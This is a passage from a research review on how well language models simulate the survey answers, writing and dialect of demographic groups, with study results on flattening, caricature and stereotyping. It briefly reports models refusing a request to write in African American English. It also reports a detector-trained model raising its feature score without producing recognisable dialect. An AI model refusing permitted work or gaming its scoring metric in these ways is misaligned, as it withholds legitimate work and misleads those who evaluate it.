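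The model was much worse at judging how large a difference would be. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference, ignoring direction, the correlation for race was −0.05, and only the correlation for place (0.48) was clearly above zero. For example, the model predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for much less time than White residents, but they actually kept them open slightly longer. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, with a variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. The model had these problems even though the prompts were unusually rich and included each person's answers to 258 earlier questions. A simulation given only a few traits would probably do worse.

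Models rely too much on political identity when simulating views on national policy. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared the answers of 18 models with those of individual participants in a large American political survey. The models relied heavily on a person's party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. They were considerably less accurate for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. Researchers might want to simulate such people partly because real surveys reach few of them. Listing the same facts about each person in a different order could also change the overall result by ten percentage points or more.

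Relying on party also distorts the links between opinions. Bang and colleagues looked at pairs of unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, and found that simulated people's views on them were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged consistently follow a party line, but most simulated people follow one. A researcher who used them to look for Republicans who want stricter climate policy would find too few.

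### Differences between countries

For countries, the prompt can determine whether a simulation appears to flatten differences or exaggerate them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure of how much of the real difference between countries survives in a simulation. For each question, they average the countries' response distributions to get a central one. They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and this centre, and average the results over all countries and questions:

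CD = average of D(*p*, *p̄*)

Here *p* is one country's response distribution for a question, *p̄* is the central distribution for that question, and D is the divergence between them. Cultural Divergence Preservation is the simulated CD divided by the human CD, as a percentage. A figure below 100 percent means the simulated countries are more alike than the real ones, and a figure above that means they are less alike.

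The researchers had four open-weight models simulate 300 people per country, using six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. Prompts that gave only a country scored between 184 and 501 percent. Prompts that added many personal attributes, including demographic details, beliefs and habits, scored between 14 and 59 percent. A third method, which expanded one-line descriptions into longer profiles, scored between 44 and 99 percent.

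Neither extreme is good evidence of what a model has learned about countries. In the country-only condition, all 300 simulated Kenyans had the same prompt, so their answers could differ only through randomness in the model's sampling. The answers probably bunched together, which raises this measure sharply. If the two groups in the parking poll were countries, the bunched simulation would score about 1,100 percent even though both averages were exactly right. A model could therefore score 501 percent even if its national averages were no further apart than the real ones.

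The attribute-rich prompts had the opposite problem. The researchers drew the attributes from one fixed list without adjusting for country. Simulated Indians and Germans were equally likely to hold a given belief or have a given lifestyle, so the two populations were bound to look alike. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the flattening. Profiles that followed each country's real mix of attributes could give quite different results.

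Jensen–Shannon divergence, the usual measure of fit, did not reveal the lost differences between countries. By this measure, the attribute-rich prompts matched each country's own response distribution best in six of the eight combinations of model and survey. In a separate test, Chae and colleagues moved each real country's distribution on the values questions 20 percent of the way towards the centre. This left 62 percent of the divergence between countries, but the added error was only 0.5 percent of the typical error in the models' simulations. A researcher who chose a prompt by its fit within countries could easily choose one that removes most of the differences between them.

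The measure also ignores direction. If a simulation exchanged Kenya's answers with Germany's, it would still score 100 percent.

### Differences between the wrong groups

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found that a model's answers to any one question were strongly biased and varied little, but that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from one question to the next. They call this pattern machine bias, and disagree both with researchers who think models represent the public and with those who think models favour particular social groups.

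Their data came from three waves of the World Values Survey in five countries: Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They divided the participants into 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models answered questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the analysis from the original files and confirmed that differences in happiness between groups simulated by the open-weight model Mixtral were typically only 29 percent as large as those between the real groups.

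When a model gives nearly the same answer for every group, it seems to represent whichever groups hold views close to that answer. In some of Boelaert and colleagues' tests, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained more than 90 percent of the variation in error. The closest groups may change from one question to the next, so researchers who ask only a few questions could easily mistake a coincidental match for a lasting preference for, say, young or well-educated people.

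da Silva and colleagues turned this analysis into three scores. All of them use the distance behind the OpinionQA score, as a share of the largest possible distance.

1. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each real group and its simulated counterpart.
2. Adaptability compares the typical distance between two simulated groups with the typical distance between two real groups. It falls below 1 whether the simulated distance is too small or too large.
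3. Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as 0. It is high when the pairs of groups that are far apart in reality are also far apart in the simulation.

The overall Population Fidelity Score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so it is zero if any one of them is zero.

da Silva and colleagues give an example with three groups that average 4, 5 and 6. If a simulation exchanges the answers of the last two, accuracy is still about 0.93 and the amount of difference is exactly right. But the correlation between the distances is −0.5, so the overall score is zero. A simulation that gave every group the same combined distribution would also have an accuracy of about 0.93 and a total of zero.

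This distance largely avoids the problem that affects η² and Cultural Divergence Preservation. In the parking poll, the two groups are half a step apart in both the real data and the bunched simulation. More generally, when one group's answers lie consistently to one side of another's, the distance equals the difference between their averages, however tightly each group's answers are bunched.

da Silva and colleagues calculated the scores for 164 combinations of model version, question and method of collecting answers. Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Even the accuracy was less impressive than it sounds. A program that gave every group the average response distribution of all the groups, ignoring their traits, scored between 0.85 and 0.91 and matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 cases.

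Across the 52 cases that used models as released by their developers, excluding Mixtral, the simulated groups differed too little in 43 and too much in nine. They always differed too little on happiness and political ideology. The nine cases with exaggerated differences all concerned religious attendance or trust. The structure correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine, so when simulated groups differed more, it was rarely the right groups that differed.

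These results seem to contradict the exaggerated party gaps that Bang and colleagues found. A likely explanation is that their profiles stated party and ideology, while the profiles here did not. Simulated Americans with a party label give answers that are too partisan, while simulated people who differ only in age, work or marital status give answers that are too similar. This pattern fits much of the evidence, but the religion and trust questions sometimes produced exaggeration without any political label.

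The median structure score of 0.06 probably understates what the best models can do. Almost all the cases involved open-weight models, many of them small, and most were versions with extra training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the only recent proprietary model in the study, had an overall score of 0.73 on religious attendance, so its structure score on that question must have been at least 0.38. It did worse on the other three questions, with overall scores between 0.27 and 0.42. The real groups also averaged only about 39 people, so some of the distances between them were due to chance, and even a perfect simulation would not have had a structure score of 1.

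da Silva and colleagues also tested cultural fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on material from a particular culture. They used a method called CultureLLM to make a German and a Mexican version of six open-weight models. The training material paired survey questions with a typical national answer, and included none of the four test questions.

On average, the training slightly lowered the overall score, by 0.024 for the German versions and 0.014 for the Mexican ones. The Mexican versions moved closer to the average Mexican response distribution, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their overall score within Mexico fell by 0.010. When they gave full answers, the German versions moved away from the German average.

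Within both countries, the amount of difference between simulated groups moved further from the real amount. Median adaptability fell from 0.75 to 0.50 in Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 in Mexico, while structure hardly changed. This may be because the training material gave only national answers, so a retired widow and a student in Germany had the same target answer.

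## Free-text experiments judged against members of the group

Researchers can test a simulation's free-text answers as well as its survey answers, but they must first decide what the text should resemble. Wang and colleagues asked members of 16 groups to write as themselves and other people to imitate them, then measured which set of texts the models' answers resembled more.

### Members, imitators and models

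The study recruited 3,200 Americans through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The groups were Black, White and Asian people; women, men and non-binary people; Black women, Black men, White women and White men; Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z; and people with attention deficit disorder, with impaired vision and with no disability. For each group, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would.

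Wang and colleagues then told four models to speak from the perspective of a group member living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question. They ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, in July and August 2023.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more asked about the political topics that best separated the groups in a national election survey, which for gender included immigration and gun regulation. The rest were annotation tasks. People of different races explained whether they found three messages toxic, and people of different genders rewrote gloomy messages positively.

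The researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" and compared the texts in six ways. Two measures count shared words and word pairs. Two use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In each pair, one measure averages the distance to all the human texts and the other uses the distance to the nearest one. The last two measures place every answer on a five-point scale, for example from conservative to liberal, and compare the response distributions and the averages. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons per question.

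When asked what life is like for the group, the models playing a White person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 for a person with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, the models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person.

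In one example of misportrayal, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The answer implies that such a person would think first of their eyesight when asked about immigration.

The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal. Members and outsiders gave similar answers, as did models given different identities, so the test had little to detect. This null result does not mean that models can replace annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues later found large errors in how group labels changed models' ratings of offensiveness.

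### What 23 out of 24 is worth

Using six measures makes the result rely less on any one way of comparing texts. But the 24 comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same 100 texts by members and the same 100 by outsiders. If either set is unusual, it can shift every measure at once.

Members and outsiders also differed in ways other than group membership. For example, 81 of the 100 non-binary participants were under 35, compared with 49 of the 100 outsiders imitating them. For many groups, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so a model may be closer to the outsiders by only a very small margin.

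Some participants probably used a chatbot to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers about life in America and flagged the suspicious ones. For non-binary people, six of the flagged texts came from outsiders and two from members, while for women, all eight came from outsiders. The researchers had no reliable way to filter these texts, so they kept them. A few chatbot texts would hardly change an average distance, but they could easily be the nearest match for many of a model's answers, which would make the outsiders look more like the model. The eight sets did not include those for White people or people with impaired vision, so the size of this problem for the other two main results is unknown.

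Outsiders also have no experience of belonging to the group, so they may write in generalities, as chat models tend to. Many members told emotional personal stories. A model could therefore resemble outsiders because both are vague, without sharing their beliefs about the group. But vagueness does not explain the answer about the border, which is specific and odd.

The evidence for misportrayal is strongest where the measures and models agree, as they do for White people, but it comes from one question put to models that are now more than three years old. Based on their account of the causes, Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models on the same kind of text with the same objective. The experiment did not test this prediction.

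### Less variety, and three possible remedies

The evidence that models flatten differences within groups is more consistent. On nearly every measure, all four models' answers varied less than those of real members. In 100 answers, those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to fall on only three of the five points on the rating scale. People rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', which weakens that comparison, but the measures that used only the text also showed less variation in the models' answers.

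When playing non-binary people, the models often wrote about how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. One real participant said they were transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who qualifies as non-binary.

The comparison was demanding because the real women differed in age and race, while the models received only the word "woman". Researchers who use short labels face the same problem. Because the models received only that label, the result does not show how much variety a fuller profile would restore.

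Wang and colleagues tried three changes. The first replaced labels with names that are distinctive of a group in American records, such as Ebony Washington or Connor Miller. On the questions about life and politics, names often brought the answers for Black women and Black men closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not all the way. Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less for White people.

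The instruction changed along with the name, from speaking from a person's perspective to speaking "exactly like" them. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 wrote noticeably different text under these two wordings even when the identity stayed the same, so some of its improvement may have come from the instruction rather than the name.

The second change was to raise GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4 the model produced nonsense, and only one of the four measures of variety reached the level of real members. That measure was the share of unusual words and word pairs, which is high in gibberish too.

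The third change was for researchers who only want a wide range of reactions, for instance to a new product, and do not need to represent any group. The study asked questions such as what harm an app for renting personalities might do, and compared demographic labels with star signs, personality types, political leanings and short random biographies. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without a demographic label. Random biographies did best on three of the four models, although their scores on one measure were inflated because the answers repeated details from the biographies.

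### Measuring caricature without human texts

Changing the identity in the prompt altered the models' answers even more than it altered the outsiders' imitations. This is a sign of caricature, which *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed a way to measure. It defines a caricature as text that is recognisably from a particular persona (individuation) and in which the persona's typical features crowd out a proper response to the topic (exaggeration).

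They had GPT-4 write comments for an online forum and answers to interview questions. The personas covered five races or ethnicities, three genders, three political leanings and three ages, plus a neutral "person". The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 100 texts for the persona on the topic, such as a non-binary person on computers and electronics. It also writes texts by an unspecified person on that topic, and texts by the persona on no given topic.
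2. To test individuation, a program trains on 80 percent of the persona's texts and the unspecified person's texts, then guesses which is which in the remainder. An accuracy of 50 percent is chance, and a simulation that scores no better cannot be a caricature.
3. To measure exaggeration, the researchers find the words that distinguish the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts. The average embeddings of these two sets of words mark the ends of a line, and each text gets a score for how far it points towards the persona's end.

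The final exaggeration score puts the result on a common scale:

exaggeration = (*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*)

Here *s* is the average score of the texts under test, *t* that of the topic-only texts and *p* that of the persona-only texts. If *t* is −0.1, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, exaggeration is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The simulation then scores halfway between the topic-only texts, which could be anyone's comments on the subject, and the persona-only texts, which give the model's generic portrayal of the group.

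The program identified every persona at better than chance, and in the interviews its accuracy was over 95 percent for all of them. Individuation therefore could not separate good interview simulations from bad ones, but exaggeration could. In the forum, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. Women and men had the lowest scores.

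Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, especially health, philosophy and religion, and education. When Cheng and colleagues made the topic of health more specific in stages, exaggeration fell at each stage. On the topic of computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote mainly about identity and activism when simulating a non-binary person, but about computers when the person's demographic group was unspecified.

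Both ends of this scale come from GPT-4, and the study collected no human texts. A high score shows that a simulation resembles the model's own generic portrayal of the group, but it doesn't show how real members would have answered. People over 80 may well talk about age when the subject is health, but it is hard to believe that real non-binary people would stray so far from the subject when writing about computers.

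A low caricature score does not guarantee that a simulation is free of stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it wrote a post in which a woman said how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner. The method detects when a persona displaces the topic, so it can miss stereotypes that don't.

### Simulated self-descriptions

Self-descriptions should be especially prone to caricature if broad topics invite it, since they are entirely about the speaker. Lutz and colleagues had five open-weight post-trained models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. They counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, here White people or men.

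Non-binary personas had the most marked words and the least varied texts. Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also had many marked words and little variety. "Resilience" and "strength" were marked words for Black personas, "faith" was one for Middle Eastern personas, and "heritage" recurred across non-White groups.

Models playing Hispanic personas sometimes wrote in another language, although every prompt was in English. OLMo-2-32B did so in 98.8 percent of its Hispanic self-descriptions when the prompt named the group in the third person, as in "Think of a Hispanic woman". It wrote all of them in English when the prompt presented the same traits in an interview format.

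Lutz and colleagues varied names and prompt format separately, so their evidence on names is cleaner than the earlier experiment's. Both names and the interview format reduced marked words in all five models. But a model would also use fewer marked words if it failed to recognise the group. For example, some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe French people, including a history enthusiast from Paris.

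Better prose also did not always bring better survey answers. For OLMo-2-7B, the best model in the study, the average distance from real groups' answers to Pew questions fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when an interview stated the person's traits. Using a name instead brought no such gain. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random answers. In 88 percent of cases it put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on a single option, though that option was often the group's most popular one.

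The study treats marked words as a fault because there is little evidence that real people's self-descriptions differ much by race or gender alone. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Tale of Two Identities* by asking 141 Americans six questions about themselves, such as their values, skills and average day. They kept the answers of the 126 who passed checks for AI-written text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions from four versions of each person's profile, producing 1,512 personas.

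The models emphasized race much more than the real participants did. The words that distinguished simulated Black people from White personas included "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience", while those that distinguished real Black participants included "analytical", "career" and "tech". Simulated Hispanic people wrote about their "abuela" (grandmother) and "salsa", and simulated Asian people about "kimchi" and "immigrant" families. Adding age, sex, occupation, nationality and relationship status did not remove the racial vocabulary.

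The models also lost more variety for some groups than for others. The table gives the average difference in meaning between texts within each group when the models were given only the person's race. The published formula cannot produce values much above 1, so the scale is unclear and the figures are useful only for comparison with each other.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
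| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

All personas of the same race had the same prompt. This would make the texts within any group more alike, including the White personas' texts, so it cannot explain why the other groups lost so much more variety. The human figures come from only 21 to 28 people per group, but they are close together and show no sign of the models' pattern.

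Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report a "novelty" score and take it to show that the models exaggerate the differences between racial groups. The score compares the spread of texts within a group with the spread across all groups, so, like η², it can rise just because a group's texts become more alike. The marked words are better evidence of exaggerated differences.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in texts about groups. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 very short stories, biographies and profiles about men and women of four races. Texts about Black Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Two stories about Black men both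 began "In a world divided by prejudice" and described almost the same hero.

A shared theme of hardship explained part of this, but the racial differences remained among texts on other themes. The gender difference was only 0.037 standard deviations, and for White and Asian Americans its direction depended on the embedding model. Lee and colleagues had no human texts to compare with, so they could not rule out that real accounts of minority lives are also more alike. The human column in the table above makes that less likely, at least for self-descriptions.

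### What a rating can hide

Free-text answers can reveal failures that multiple-choice answers hide. When Wang and colleagues converted political answers to a five-point scale, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were not much more liberal than the people they were imitating, which would have counted in the models' favour in a survey comparison. Yet the same answers could be too uniform, or describe a blind person's view of immigration in terms of what that person could not see.

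Text can also be more flattering than a rating. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, a program scored the emotional tone of each text from −1 to 1. Texts from simulated Hispanic people averaged 0.81, while those from real Hispanic people averaged 0.48, and the models' texts were more positive than people's for every race. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants found AI-written character profiles unrealistically positive. They also found them more stereotypical than profiles by human specialists in computer design, but clearer and more informative.

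Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, compared 193 human annotators with five open-source models in a study of stereotypes about 50 groups, each combining several traits. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and privileged groups, such as White heterosexual men, more positively.

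The average distance between human and model responses was 1.5 to 2 times the distance between people's own responses on different traits. The models also matched some groups better than others, and every model fell below the researchers' four-fifths threshold for equal accuracy across groups on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

In this task models gave opinions about groups, whereas in the self-descriptions they spoke as members, and the two studies used different models. The contrast is still a reason not to treat warm prose as a sign that a model will give favourable opinions of a group. A researcher studying prejudice could get opposite impressions from the two formats.

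### Newer models

Neither study that compared simulated text with members' own writing used a model released after 2024. It is hard to tell how much the models improved between the two studies, because the studies asked different questions and measured variety differently. GPT-4o's text in 2025 still had the same basic faults as GPT-4's in 2023. It emphasized identity too much and varied too little.

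Indirect evidence suggests that the narrowing continued in somewhat later models. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 occupations, created by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The models made nearly all housekeepers Hispanic and included almost no Black workers in many occupations. This task differs from impersonation because the models chose each person's race instead of being given it, but they again replaced a varied population with its most typical member.

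Researchers also need to be careful when using general tests of variety as evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similarity scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 between different models' answers to open-ended questions. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) points out that two answers to the same prompt share a language, a topic and a chatty style even if their ideas have nothing in common. These shared features account for much of a baseline similarity of about 0.7. To show that a simulated group is too uniform, a study needs real people's answers to the same question.

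*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of methods for validating simulations, describes a comparison that avoided the problem of participants using chatbots by taking its questions and human answers from research done before ChatGPT existed. The models' answers were more alike and more positive than the human ones, and both differences were larger for sensitive subjects such as descriptions of social groups. The pattern held across several models and wordings.

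*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026) found that stereotypes also appear in AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Asian male personas scored higher on submissiveness than White ones. In open-weight models, Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas scored higher on aggression.

They also interviewed 12 users, who disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypical. Some disliked open references to race but still expected a companion's answers to be culturally distinctive. A developer would not satisfy all users by either removing every marked word or keeping them all.

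## Dialect and voice: what speakers judge and what grammar counts show

A model can give an opinion that a group's members share but word it in a way none of them would. Researchers have studied this most closely in African American English. Some ask Black Americans how authentic a model's text sounds, and others count how often the model uses the dialect's grammar. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions, even about the same model.

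### A dialect with its own grammar

African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, as do some other people. It differs between regions and generations, and many speakers switch between it and standard English depending on the situation. As De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, point out, linguists have recognised it as a rule-governed system since William Labov's work in the 1970s. Three of its features come up in most studies:

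- Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be walking to school".
- Null copula is the omission of a form of "to be", as in "she fun".
- Negative concord is the use of several negative words to express a single negation, as in "I don't never have no problems".

An imitator who treats "be" as a slang word for "is" will get the dialect wrong. "He be walking to school" means he usually walks, so it can be true while he is in bed.

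### Black Americans' ratings of model text

For *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans made 8,654 judgements of 1,357 short passages. Each passage began with real words from an interview with a Black American or from a tweet in the dialect, followed by either the person's own next words or a continuation by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. Raters judged only the continuation and did not know who or what had written it.

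The researchers told the models to write in African American English and included two to five real examples in the prompt. Without examples, all three models had refused, ignored the instruction or lost track of the conversation.

Raters scored their agreement with six statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average score for people's own words and the range across the three models.

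| Statement about the continuation | Interviews, people | Interviews, models | Tweets, people | Tweets, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It follows coherently | 0.35 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.43 to 0.64 |
| It has features of the dialect | 0.18 | 0.72 to 1.18 | −0.57 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| It sounds like a Black American | 0.39 | 0.85 to 1.01 | −0.30 | 0.22 to 0.79 |
| It sounds like a White American | −0.23 | −0.83 to −0.49 | −0.65 | −1.07 to −0.96 |
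| It sounds like mockery of Black speech | −0.88 | −0.74 to −0.46 | −0.79 | −0.57 to 0.14 |
| It would offend me from a chatbot | −0.78 | −0.86 to −0.53 | −0.96 | −0.57 to −0.07 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' text was as authentic as the interview transcripts and, on average, not mocking, except for Llama's tweets, which raters found slightly mocking. Some individual passages were much worse than average. One rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral passage containing "ah wuz livin' in dat kinda environment" sounded like mockery.

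The low scores for real tweets in the dialect are harder to explain. For comparison, the raters judged real interviews from American public radio, which are in standard English. The interviews scored 0.15 on sounding like a Black American, higher than the tweets. On having features of the dialect, the two scored almost the same, with −0.55 for the interviews and −0.57 for the tweets.

The second half of a tweet may contain no dialect features, and the near-zero coherence score suggests that many of these fragments were hard to follow. Some of the tweets may also have come from people imitating Black speech, which Sandoval and colleagues describe as common on social media. The interview transcripts contained notes about laughter and other transcription marks that may have looked odd. The models' higher scores therefore show that readers can find a model's version of the dialect more convincing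 than real examples, not that models write it better than its speakers do.

### Counting the grammar

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, wrote programs to detect seven grammatical features instead of using raters. They ran the programs on 272 interviews with speakers and about 110,000 tweets, and then on interviews and tweets generated by GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 and a smaller version of Llama 3 than Sandoval and colleagues used. The table gives uses per 10,000 sentences for five of the features and two of the models. "Done" here marks a completed action, as in "I done lost my wallet".

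| Feature | Interviews: people | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini | Tweets: people | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 14 | 11 | 44 | 4 | 88 |
| Null copula | 355 | 291 | 633 | 255 | 254 | 255 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 231 | 23 | 250 | 267 | 205 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 159 | 0.7 | 242 | 881 | 116 |
| "Done" | 11 | 2 | 0.1 | 14 | 66 | 3 |

The remaining features were double modals ("might can") and double comparatives ("more happier"), which all three models used less than people did. Across seven features and three models, the models fell below the human rate in 17 of 21 comparisons for interviews. For tweets, they were below it in 14, above it in four and equal to it in three. The paper's introduction gives Llama's use of habitual "be" as 14 percent of the human rate, but the paper's counts work out to 46 percent in interviews and 10 percent in tweets.

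Some of these counts are doubtful. The detectors matched hand labels on at least 96 percent of test sentences, but most sentences contain none of these features. A program that never reported a null copula would also be right about 96 percent of the time. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist label 500 conversational turns from the same collection of interviews. The linguist found habitual "be" in 14 turns and negative concord in 12, whereas Dunlap and McCoy's program found negative concord 17 times as often as habitual "be". The studies sampled different interviews, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

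The counts for "ain't" are more trustworthy, since a program only has to find the word. GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" seven times in nearly 98,000 interview sentences. At the human rate, it would have used the word more than 800 times.

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten of each model's interviews. Many described poverty, violence and an absent father, followed by an escape through basketball or the army. Others expressed pride in Black history or a wish to mentor younger people. The same phrases recurred across the stories, as often happens in identity-prompted text, and all three models' sentences were more positive on average than people's. Dunlap and McCoy did not count how often hardship came up in the real interviews, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. The similar plots are still good evidence of stereotyping, because the interviews were supposed to describe 1,000 different lives.

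### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models cannot fully explain the studies' different results, because both tested GPT-4o-mini. Raters gave it the highest score of any model for dialect features, but in the other study's interviews it almost never used "ain't" or "done".

The prompts probably explain much of this. In their prompt for tweets, Dunlap and McCoy asked for African American Vernacular English, another name for the dialect. In their published prompt for interviews, they gave the speaker's race, gender and city and asked for a natural, conversational life story, but did not mention the dialect. GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" about 160 times as often in tweets as in interviews; for people, the ratio was about three. The model could evidently produce the word but seldom did unless asked for the dialect.

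De Timmerman and colleagues did the opposite, putting real speech in the prompt without requesting the dialect. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini five turns of a real conversation and a summary of what the next speaker would say, then asked them to write that turn. At least one of five dialect features appeared in 5.0 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns, compared with 14 percent of the real ones. The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true rate could be between about 9 and 22 percent.

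Together, the studies cover all four combinations:

| Task | Real speech in the prompt | Request for the dialect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-story interviews | No | No | Most features below the human rate |
| Sets of tweets | No | Yes | Most below it, some far above |
| Next turn of a conversation | Yes | No | Features about half as common as in real turns, or less |
| Continuations of interviews and tweets | Yes | Yes | Readers saw more dialect features than in the real text |

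The models, genres and measures differ from row to row, so the table cannot separate the effect of the request from that of the examples. It does suggest that real speech alone is not enough to make a model keep to the dialect. Being able to identify the grammar is not enough either. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini was the best of the tested systems at identifying dialect features in people's speech, but it used them least in its own writing. These were small models from 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

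Length also matters. Sandoval and colleagues limited continuations to about 125 words on a subject that a real speaker had already chosen. Dunlap and McCoy asked for 4,000 to 5,000 words about a whole life, so the model had to invent a childhood. A rater who sees one short passage also can't tell that the model has written much the same thing hundreds of times.

Finally, the two methods measure different things. Readers can recognise a dialect from one or two conspicuous features and are unlikely to notice that a rarer one is missing, while in a feature count, both overuse and underuse are errors. Llama used "ain't" in tweets at more than three times the human rate, which took it further from real usage but may have made the dialect easier to recognise.

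Real speakers often use none of the features that readers look for. Of the 100 five-turn passages that De Timmerman and colleagues labelled by hand, 37 contained none of the five features. A model that puts some dialect into every passage will therefore seem more typical of the group than many of its members. This is a form of caricature, but it makes the text seem more authentic. Such text would mislead a linguist who used it to study how people talk, but it might help someone posing as a member of the group.

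### Other varieties

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) used both human judgments and grammar counts to test models they had trained to write Indian, Northern British and Australian English. They first trained a small Llama model on answers that software had rewritten in each variety. Two people familiar with each variety then compared its output with that of the ordinary chat version. Excluding ties, they judged the retrained model more dialectal 84 percent of the time for Indian English, 87 percent for Northern British and 48 percent for Australian, which is no better than chance.

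The researchers then trained the model further in several ways. One method rewarded it mainly for each dialect feature that an automatic detector found in its answers. Another trained it on pairs of answers, one in the dialect and one in standard English, to prefer the dialect version. The detector found the most features after the first method. But when people chose the most dialectal of three answers, the second method's answers got about half the votes for Indian and Northern British English, compared with the third expected by chance.

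The detector-trained Llama's output also had the fewest recognisable dialect markers in a separate count. The model had raised its detector score without producing dialect that people or another program could easily recognise. The human results are tentative because each variety had only two raters, who often disagreed. Still, they give reason not to treat any one program's feature count as the true amount of dialect in a text.

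Better imitation can also bring more stereotyping. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. When it was not told to imitate them, GPT-3.5 kept 16 percent of the distinctive features of Indian messages in its replies, 13 percent for Nigerian and 3 percent for Scottish, compared with 78 percent for standard American English.

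Native speakers rated replies that the models wrote with and without an instruction to match the writer's style. With the instruction, GPT-3.5's replies scored 9 percent higher for stereotyping. GPT-4's imitations seemed warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but scored 18 percent higher for stereotyping. One Nigerian speaker was glad that the model answered "like people like me". A Singaporean speaker found the exaggerated Singlish (Singaporean English) in one reply "slightly cringeworthy".

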